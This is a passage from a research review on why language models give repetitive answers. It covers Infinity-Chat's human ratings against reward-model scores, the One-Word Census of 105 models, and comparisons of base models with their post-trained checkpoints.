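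Both changes narrow the claims as the criticism would require, since two regions in a plot need not correspond to two ideas. The timing alone doesn't show why the wording changed, and Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. They acknowledge as a limitation that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation. Their main conclusion has not changed, and the revised abstract still reports "a pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect".

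## Infinity-Chat's human ratings and what reward models miss

NoveltyBench combines quality and variety in its utility score, while Infinity-Chat assesses them separately. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings to test whether automatic scoring gives equal scores to different but equally good answers. If it doesn't, training a model to earn high scores could reduce variety.

### Twenty-five opinions on every answer

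Jiang and colleagues picked 50 of their 100 test prompts at random. For each prompt, they pooled all the models' answers, sorted them into 15 clusters and took one answer from each cluster. These 750 answers are more varied than the models' usual output, because small and large clusters contribute equally. There are only about ten answers per model, too few to rank the models by quality.

Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 (extremely poor) to 5 (excellent), which makes 18,750 ratings. For each of 500 pairs of answers, ten pairs per prompt, 25 people chose the better answer or called the two similar. These 12,500 judgements bring the total to 31,250. The 2,296 participants all spoke English as their first language, and about 85% were American, British or Canadian.

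In one task, a user wanted a Google ad for a mobile car-cleaning service, with two sentences of at most 30 characters each. Participants saw two ads, both over the limit. Someone who checks the length might reject an ad that others find lively. If 15 people give an ad a 5, five give it a 4, and five who counted the characters give it a 1, the average is 4. Another ad that gets five 5s, fifteen 4s and five 3s has the same average.

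Jiang and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose rating $i$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 when all five ratings are equally common. Both ads score 1.37, because their ratings split 60%, 20% and 20%. Entropy measures how evenly people spread over the ratings but not how far apart those ratings are, so it doesn't show that five people thought the first ad was terrible.

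### How closely automatic scores follow people

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. For 56 language models, they used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds an answer. It comes from the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for the answer's length of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})^{-1/N}$$

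They reversed the sign so that more predictable answers scored higher. They also took scores from six reward models and four judges. The four judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, each used with two sets of instructions, one for rating overall quality and the other for rating helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

The table shows the average correlation between each kind of score and human judgments. For pairs, the correlation is between the difference in the two answers' scores and people's preference between them.

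| | All 750 answers | 600 answers closest in rating | 120 most disputed answers | All 500 pairs | 300 pairs most often called similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Judges | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The paper describes these correlations as Pearson's in the main text and the checklist at the end, but as Spearman's in the figure and table captions. Pearson's measures how well a straight line fits the scores, while Spearman's compares only the order of the answers. Spearman's is more likely, because the captions accompany the numbers. The 56 language models' results also lie close together, between 0.32 and 0.40 on the full set, whereas a few answers with extreme perplexity could easily have made Pearson correlations differ more.

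All three kinds of score agree only weakly with human judgments, even on the full set. Perplexity does slightly better than reward models on ratings and much better on pairs, even though it isn't designed to measure quality. People may prefer predictable answers, or the sample may contain garbled answers that people dislike and language models assign low probability to.

The averages also hide large differences between reward models. The best, an 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI, had correlations of 0.46 on ratings and 0.40 on pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which provides NoveltyBench's quality scores, reached 0.39 on ratings but only 0.16 on pairs. Averaging NoveltyBench's utility scores over many prompts evens out random errors, but its quality score for any single answer is not very reliable. These correlations don't show whether the model systematically scores unusual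 answers too low.

### How a small score gap can produce repetition

Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people consider equally good, and that training then teaches a model to favour one of them. The mathematics of training shows how this could happen. Developers commonly train a model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probabilities that best satisfy both aims:

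$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to call time a river or a thief, and people like both metaphors equally. If the reward model scores the river 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the river becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the thief, and the split goes from 50–50 to 88–12. A gap of 0.5 would give the river over 99%. With equal rewards, the split would stay at 50–50.

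Better reward models might not be enough to prevent this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, average reward is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. If two answers tie, the average reward is the same whether the model uses both or only one, so maximising it doesn't favour keeping both.

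### Correlations fall when the range narrows

Jiang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations on similar-quality answers as evidence that automatic scores are less reliable there. But correlations tend to fall when the range of quality narrows, even if the scoring is just as accurate. For example, a reward model whose scores are typically off by half a point will almost always rank an answer worth 5 above one worth 1, but it will do little better than chance on answers worth 4.0 and 4.1.

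Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries have met the same problem. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared only systems with small differences in score, as researchers usually do in practice, their best estimate of the correlation between the word-overlap score ROUGE and human judgements was near zero (*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, 2022). *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that human evaluations also have trouble separating systems of similar quality.

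A standard formula gives the correlation to expect if the range narrows but accuracy stays the same:

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

$r$ is the correlation on the full set, and $u$ is the spread of ratings in the selected answers divided by the spread in the full set. If average ratings roughly follow a bell curve, keeping the 80%, 60% or 40% of answers closest in rating gives a $u$ of 0.66, 0.46 or 0.30. The table compares the resulting predictions with the correlations in the paper's appendix.

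| Answers kept | Language models: reported (expected) | Reward models: reported (expected) | Judges: reported (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.23) | 0.16 (0.21) |
| 60% | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.14 (0.15) |
| 40% | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.09) |

The narrower range is enough to explain most or all of the drop. The reported correlations are at most 0.05 below the expected ones, and several are higher. With 600 answers, chance could move a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction. The calculation is rough, since real ratings don't follow a perfect bell curve and the formula strictly applies to Pearson correlations. Still, these results are not good evidence that automatic scoring gets worse when answers are similar in quality.

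### Other ways of choosing similar answers

Jiang and colleagues tried several other ways of selecting similar answers and report that their findings hold for all of them. But the results depend heavily on whether answers are selected from all prompts together or within each prompt. The table above uses selections from all prompts together, so answers to unrelated requests end up in the same group.

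For each prompt, the within-prompt selections included only the answers with the closest ratings. With 60% of the answers kept, the language models' correlations rose from 0.36 to between 0.37 and 0.41, depending on the method. The reward models' correlations fell slightly, from 0.33 to between 0.28 and 0.31, and the judges' fell further, from 0.31 to between 0.22 and 0.26.

Selecting within each prompt is closer to how training works, because training uses the reward model to compare answers to the same request. But it doesn't settle the question either, because the paper appears to calculate one correlation over all the selected answers, so differences between prompts still affect the result. If people rate every joke low and every recipe high, a reward model that does the same will correlate well with their ratings even if it can't tell a better joke from a worse one.

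The pairs avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. The reward models' low average of 0.20 on all 500 pairs is therefore the most relevant result for training. The drop to 0.09 on pairs that people often called similar is much weaker evidence, because the preferences in those pairs also cover a narrower range.

### Disputed answers have less reliable averages

Selecting disputed answers also narrows the range of average ratings. An answer with an average of 4.8 can't have high entropy, because nearly everyone must have given it a 5. The highest entropy requires an equal split over all five ratings, which gives an average of 3. The most disputed answers therefore tend to have averages near 3.

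Their averages also contain more chance variation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noise in human ratings keeps even a perfect automatic score from reaching a correlation of 1 with them. Suppose that individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the true averages of different answers have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 25 ratings per answer, a perfect score would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the average ratings. If the standard deviations were 1.5 and 0.3 instead, the correlation would be only about 0.71.

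The evidence that reward models and judges do worse on disputed answers is weak. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement in six ways. On the 120 most disputed answers by each measure, the reward models' average correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.36, and for three of the six measures it was no lower than on the full set. With so few answers, chance could shift each figure by about 0.17.

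The language models' correlations fell for all six measures, to between 0.06 and 0.29. A narrow range and noisy averages probably can't explain all of this, because the reward models were tested on the same answers and human ratings. Perplexity may actually predict ratings less well when people disagree about an answer. *Beyond correlation* (2024) supports examining such answers separately, because an overall correlation can hide how automatic scores behave when human judgements are uncertain.

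For pairs, the measure of disagreement is flawed because it can be as high when everyone calls the two answers similar as when people are evenly split. It equals 1 minus the share of people who chose the more popular answer, with each vote for "similar" counting as half a vote for that answer. If 12 people prefer the first ad, 12 prefer the second and one calls them similar, the disagreement is 0.5, the highest value possible. It is also 0.5 if all 25 people call the ads similar. The reward models' average fell from 0.20 to 0.10 on the 400 pairs with the highest disagreement, but some of those may be pairs that most people considered similar.

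### Correlation does not measure the size of the gap

Even without these problems, a correlation would not test the argument about training, because correlation ignores the size of score differences. Suppose people consider three metaphors equally good. One reward model gives them 7.00, 7.01 and 6.99, and another gives them 2, 9 and 5. Any small differences in the measured human ratings are noise, so any reward model, even a good one, should have a low correlation with them. But only the second model would push training strongly towards one metaphor.

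*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a more direct test, a "Ties" subset of questions with several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. When the second condition holds, the training signal for being correct is stronger than the signal for favouring one correct answer over another.

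Infinity-Chat's 500 pairs could support a similar test for open-ended prompts. Researchers could compare a reward model's score gaps on pairs that most people called similar with its gaps on pairs that had a clear winner. Gaps of about the same size in both groups would support Jiang and colleagues' argument much better than the falling correlations do. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined only other claims in the paper, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with human ratings while accounting for the narrower range.

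## The One-Word Census: exact matching across 105 models

NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat rely on other models to judge whether two answers are alike, and those models make mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids this by asking for answers so short that a program can match them exactly. It sent 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, eight times each. The models, from more than twenty labs, range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are much more current than those of the other two benchmarks.

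Every prompt except "Pick a word." names a category, such as a fruit, a painter, a virtue or a car brand. Each prompt starts a new conversation, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. The program puts each reply in lower case, removes punctuation and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." counts as "blue". It also treats singulars and plurals as the same answer, and does the same for a short list of variants, such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". Of the replies, 99.5% contained a usable answer.

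Exact matching needs no similarity cut-off, so the dispute over Infinity-Chat's embedding baseline doesn't arise. Limiting answers to one word also removes differences in length and formatting. In a pilot test, Parikh compared free-form answers by their embeddings, and those differences made ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, look like the clearest outlier. When limited to one word, ERNIE gave rather conventional answers, none of them unique to it.

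### Measuring how unusual an answer is

The Census scores an answer by its surprisal, which is high if other models rarely give that answer. If a share $p$ of the other models' answers to a prompt are the same, the surprisal in bits is

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

Each halving of $p$ adds one bit. "Oak" makes up about 95% of the answers to the tree prompt, so it scores $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.07$ bits. An answer that the other models give one time in 16 scores 4 bits. The formula would give an infinite score to an answer that no other model gave, so the Census adds one to every count. With about 830 answers from other models, a unique answer then scores a little under 10 bits.

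A model's overall score is its average over all its answers, so a few rare answers can raise it a lot. If a model gives the usual answer, "oak", in seven of eight conversations and a unique answer in the other, its average for the tree prompt is about 1.3 bits.

Surprisal does not measure how much a model varies its own answers. If the other models split evenly between four answers to a prompt, a model that always gives the same one of the four scores 2 bits, and so does a model that gives all four equally often. A model that gives the same rare answer every time has high surprisal but no variety.

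The Census therefore measures variety separately, as the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. Multiplying this by eight gives the same kind of count as NoveltyBench's distinct-k. By this measure, 88 of the 105 models give about 2.4 or fewer different answers per eight runs.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found similar repetition in a separate study of 165 models. To identify models by their habitual answers, Bruckner asked for things like a random number, a random animal or a favourite colour in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each model usually answered each prompt 30 times, with reasoning turned off. In the median case, a model's most common answer to a prompt made up 71% of its answers to that prompt. Many of the prompts asked for a random choice, so a model that favoured one answer was failing at the task.

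### Oak, hammer and serendipity

In 28 of the Census's 96 categories, one answer makes up at least 80% of the answers from all models combined. Such answers include "Sahara" for a desert (99%), "hammer" for a tool (95%), "Toyota" for a car brand (94%) and "carrot" for a vegetable (92%). In the median category, the most common answer makes up 58%. Models agree least on virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", makes up 23%.

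Two randomly chosen answers to the tree prompt would both be "oak" about 90% of the time. No company supplies more than a small part of the answers, so most of those matches are between different companies' models. This is much more direct evidence that different models answer alike than an average cosine similarity, though only for very short answers.

Some of these categories have an obvious answer. Most people would probably also name Everest if asked for a mountain. "Pick a word" has no obvious answer, yet the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers, or 46%. The next most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times. The models gave 122 different words in all.

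The models are not simply repeating the most common words in their training text. Parikh compared the answers with word frequencies from several large collections of text. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models gave it just four times in 828 answers to the vegetable prompt. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

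Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the next one. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventors other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. Asking for something unusual had a similar result in an earlier round with 44 models. "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the ordinary prompt, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

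### Which models give unusual answers

The table shows average surprisal by type of model.

| Type | Models | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| US frontier labs | 53 | 1.54 bits |
| Enterprise | 7 | 1.56 bits |
| Chinese labs | 27 | 1.59 bits |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 bits |
| Persona- and community-tuned models | 6 | 2.50 bits |

The remaining model, the search assistant Sonar, scored 2.03. Persona-tuned models are mostly existing models adapted for role play or a distinctive voice. The gap of about one bit between them and the US frontier models means that other models are typically about half as likely to give a persona-tuned model's answer as a US frontier model's.

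The average for small open models depends heavily on Microsoft's Phi-4, which had the highest score in the Census at 5.30 bits. If Phi-4 is one of the 11, as its size suggests, the other ten average about 2.0 bits. Without Phi-4, the order of the types would stay the same, but the gap would be much smaller.

Small models don't cause the overall agreement. The top answer's average share is 64% among the 87 models in the first three rows, compared with 56% among the other 18. "Serendipity" accounts for 49% of the words picked by the 87 models, compared with 28% for the other 18.

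Models can be unusual for different reasons. The next table adds the number of different answers in eight runs, calculated from the Census's variety figure.

| Model | Average surprisal | Answers other than the most common one | Different answers in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 55% | 4.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.51 | 56% | 1.5 |
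| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.99 | 51% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

Llama 4 Scout gives the most common answer as rarely as WizardLM-2 does, but it mostly repeats its own answers, while WizardLM-2 gives a wide range. Claude Fable 5 also repeats itself, answering "gouda" to the cheese prompt and "mango" to the fruit prompt in all eight runs.

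Across all 105 models, surprisal and variety have a correlation of 0.85, because a model that draws from a wide range gives rare answers more often. To separate the two, Parikh also scored each model on only its most frequent answer in each category. The ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. WizardLM-2's surprisal fell from 3.04 to 1.95 bits, while Fable 5's stayed about the same.

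The Census can reliably separate models that differ widely, but not models with neighbouring ranks. When Parikh split the categories into two random halves, the two rankings typically correlated at 0.87. Removing each model's relatives from the comparison hardly changed the order.

### Are newer models more conventional?

Parikh looked for a trend over time in six model families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek. Later releases tended to have somewhat lower surprisal (correlation −0.27), and chance alone would produce a trend this strong only about 4% of the time. But the sequence of releases mixes product tiers. Gemini's, for example, starts with the large 2.5 Pro and later includes many smaller Flash models. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

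Although there is no overall trend, the pattern differs by model family. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, even within tiers. GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 bits and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24. Claude models also became more conventional until Opus 4.5, which at 1.00 bits is the most conventional model in the Census. Several later Claude models were less conventional, including Opus 5 (1.67), Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), but Sonnet 5 (1.19), Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed near the bottom.

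Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40, which would rarely occur by chance. However, Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the results, and leaving out the family that doesn't fit will strengthen almost any trend.

DeepSeek's score roughly doubled between releases, from 1.61 bits for the March 2025 version of V3 to 3.23 for v3.2. Both come from the same original pretraining run, so the difference arose in later training.

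### Reasoning and temperature

The Census used each model's default reasoning setting. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, Parikh ran the prompts both ways. These models averaged 1.54 bits of surprisal with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default.

This difference of 0.56 bits is more than half the gap between US frontier models and persona-tuned ones. Some of that gap may therefore come from reasoning, since older and community-made models are less likely to reason by default. Reasoning could also explain some of the decline over releases in some families. In Infinity-Chat, by contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 repeated itself less than GPT-4o. But those two models differ in more than reasoning, while the Census compared each model with itself.

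Temperature is harder to control. Parikh repeated the whole test at a requested temperature of 0. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the answers did not become noticeably less varied.

The test can miss models that do follow the setting, because it counts only a fall of at least 0.05 in the number of different answers per run. Over four runs, the lowest possible value is 0.25, so the value for a model that almost always repeats itself can hardly fall any further. Company documentation does confirm the problem for some models. According to OpenRouter, which Parikh used to reach the models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings, as Claude Sonnet 5 does. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* states that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only with reasoning off, and that older GPT-5 models don't accept one.

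Some of the most unusual models that did respond became much more conventional. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of any model at that setting. Phi-4 fell to 3.32 but stayed first. The Census therefore compares models as their providers serve them, and can't show how they would rank if they all sampled with equal randomness.

### The comparison with people

Psychologists have collected people's answers to this kind of prompt for decades to find out which members of a category come to mind most easily. Parikh used norms for 20 categories from Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky (2004), which list how many American undergraduates gave each answer first.

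On average, the top answer accounts for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The models' answers are more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The table shows how far the shares of particular answers can differ.

| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
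| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

Occupation and country are the two exceptions. The difference for occupation is tiny, and most people named the country they lived in. Models may avoid "tomato" because it is botanically a fruit, but no similar reason explains why they almost never say "orange".

The 69% pools eight answers from each model, while each person contributed only their first answer. Parikh corrected for this in 14 categories by counting only each model's most frequent answer. The top answer then made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of people's, so repetition within models doesn't explain the gap. Models and people had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories.

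The comparison is still not a matched experiment. The American participants had 30 seconds to list as many examples as they could, according to *Category Exemplars Normed in Canada* (Kantner and Lindsay, 2014). A person who is about to list ten trees may start with a different one than a person who has to choose a single tree. Some norming studies ask for only one answer, according to *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022), and those would be closer to the Census.

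The difference in procedure probably matters less than it seems. Kantner and Lindsay asked Canadian students to write down only the first four examples that came to mind. For the top answers in each category, the share of students who gave them first correlated at 0.74 with the American figures, or 0.88 without the country category. This makes it unlikely that the low American figures are due only to the 30-second task, though a correlation doesn't prove that the shares were equally large.

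Wording may matter more. The Census worded six categories differently from the norms, so Parikh reran those six with the norms' wording on an earlier set of 44 models. For "a precious stone", 88% of the models' answers were "diamond", compared with 30% for "a gemstone", the wording in the main Census. Two phrases with nearly the same meaning can thus make models look very uniform or quite varied, and each model was given only one phrase per category.

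The human answers are also about twenty years old and come from a narrow group. Norms change with time and place. According to Banks and Connell, the top American answers for dances were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, and ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004. *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (Zheng, Brady and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,011 adults aged 18 to 85 because most earlier norms relied on young people at universities. Its results for precious stones closely matched recent British ones, but its results for birds differed a good deal. A more mixed group than the American students would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap between people and models.

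The 20 categories may exaggerate how uniform models are in general, since the top answer's average share was 69% there but the median over all 96 categories was 58%. The 105 models are also less independent than 105 people would be, because 16 of them are GPT models. Neither problem is big enough to explain the gap between 95% and 31% for "oak". The models are very likely more concentrated than people on these categories, although the ratio of about two to one is uncertain. The students are a stronger human baseline than NoveltyBench's eight authors, because they could not have known that anyone would compare them with language models.

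### What one-word answers leave out

Asking for a single word might itself push models towards the obvious choice. To check, Parikh sent the same prompts without the one-word limit and took the first answer in each reply. "Oak" was again the answer about 95% of the time, and "apple" stayed at about 84%. Names were an exception: the most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh, whose name doesn't fit as well into one word, without it.

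The ranking of models changed more. Their scores with and without the word limit correlated at only 0.58, so a model that gives unusual one-word answers may not stand out when it can write a sentence. The Census is better evidence about models as a group than about which one a writer should choose.

The requested format also affects how much answers vary. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated the 31-prompt July version of the Census but asked for each answer in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" to the colour prompt in ordinary chat, but did so every time in JSON. XML, another data format, had about the same overall effect, while asking for the answer in square brackets made answers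 slightly more varied. Software often requests JSON from a model, so its users may get more uniform answers than people using the same model in a chat window.

A short story involves hundreds of choices, each of which depends on the ones before it. Whether two models name the same tree may not predict how similar their stories about a tree would be. Real requests also contain details that may lead models to different answers, or to the same one. The Census doesn't test tone, style, structure or longer conversations, and all its prompts are in English.

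The census also has no quality score. For most of its prompts this matters little, because "elm" is as good an answer as "oak". But a wrong answer gets a high surprisal, just as a rare correct one does. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave, and 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the others, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, didn't belong to the category. Even a valid rare answer may not be useful. A teacher who wants an example of a mineral for ten-year-olds is better off with "quartz" than "pectolite".

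## Base models compared with the chat models made from them

The main results of NoveltyBench, Infinity-Chat and the One-Word Census all come from chat models, so they can't show whether post-training made those models repetitive. That requires comparing a chat model with its base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the base models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini private, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them much smaller.

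The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model families are especially useful for this comparison because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. OLMo 3 has its own base models, while Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

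### Random numbers, games and poems

Random numbers allow a clean comparison because everyone agrees on how the answers should be spread. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 usable replies from each model, after discarding a small fraction that were unusable. The base model spread its numbers fairly evenly. All four post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version gave it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

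They also asked for ten random numbers in one reply. Ten truly random numbers from this range typically include about three repeats, and only about one attempt in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base model and zero for every post-trained version.

In some games, a predictable player is easier to beat. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that used the probabilities of their next moves to choose the best reply. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70B models.

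| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimisation | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best at both games. In rock-paper-scissors, preference optimisation lowered Tülu's score by about twice as many points as supervised fine-tuning did, but in hide-and-seek supervised fine-tuning lowered it somewhat more.

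In a third test, people compared short poems by the base model and two chat versions, five per model on each of four topics. On every topic, the poem people judged most original was by the base model, and the one they judged most pleasant was by a chat version. The base model's poems also had the lowest typical rank when people chose which they preferred. Four topics is a small sample, and counting only the winning poem favours a model whose poems vary a lot, because a few very odd ones are enough to win.

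### The Census checkpoints

Parikh gave the Census's 96 one-word prompts to base models and their later checkpoints, 20 times each. The table shows the average entropy of each checkpoint's answers in bits. The maximum for 20 answers is 4.3 bits.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
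| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

An entropy of 3.19 bits corresponds to about nine equally common answers, and 1.09 bits to about two. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 88% of the total fall in the 32B model and 73% in the 7B one. In Tülu 3, the later stages made almost no difference.

The base models' figures are hard to interpret because a base model may follow "Name a tree" with "Name a flower" instead of naming a tree. Part of the first drop therefore comes from the model learning to answer the request.

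Parikh got around this by reading the models' probabilities instead of sampling answers. For each category, he compared about six answers that were popular among the 105 chat models. The 32B base model already ranked the chat models' most common answer first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. After supervised fine-tuning the figure was still 68%, but the model favoured that answer more strongly, with its share of the compared answers' combined probability rising from 44% to 58%.

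That rise is small compared with the fall in entropy. Much of the fall probably came from outside the six answers, where a base model's output includes both less obvious trees and text that doesn't name a tree. The entropy figures don't separate the two.

"Serendipity" is an exception to the pattern of chat models favouring answers that their base models already favoured. The 32B base model never chose the word in about 200 requests to pick one. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's top answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples contained it. Preference optimisation then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

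### How a prompt can make a base model repetitive

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* goes further and argues that supervised fine-tuning only reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model had already learned. One test used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. Given only the start of a sentence containing a metaphor for time, Llama compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the same text, Llama called time a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo called it a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

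Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers about time are unusually repetitive. For nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, each model's most common metaphor made up an average of 34% of its answers under the same prompt. One metaphor still clearly stood out, but the answers varied plenty.

Giving the base model three example metaphors also made its answers more alike, but the choice of examples mattered a great deal. After three well-known metaphors, Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. After three less conventional ones, that fell to 29%, and the rest of its answers contained 26 other metaphors. A base model's variety therefore depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles, so there is no single level to compare with a chat model's.

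The researchers also tested what fine-tuning can teach by fine-tuning the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model's most common metaphor for each of the five topics then made up 39% of its answers on average. When they added one example per topic that used the most common metaphor, the average rose to 69%. When they instead added one odd metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it.

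The paper concludes that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, but this holds only when the training data contains a single example of it. The model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies. Real post-training uses millions of examples, which can easily repeat an idea that often.

### Imitation or preferences?

Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation narrows a model's answers more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces three training routes from the same OLMo 3 7B base model, using 13 checkpoints. The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning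 or preference optimisation.

The study used 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. Its main measure was the average embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
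|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages and ended up with similarly varied answers, but they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training examples. All of Think's fine-tuning examples came from two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

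Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62%. Training on the broader examples recovered a median of 40% of that loss, so imitation can widen the range of a model's answers as well as narrow it. But only Think's examples contain long written-out reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether that or the number of sources mattered.

The reasoning step doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 18%, but on almost every task the answers became no more varied. In the Census, by contrast, turning reasoning off made most models' answers less conventional. That comparison used other models and measured how unusual their answers were, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

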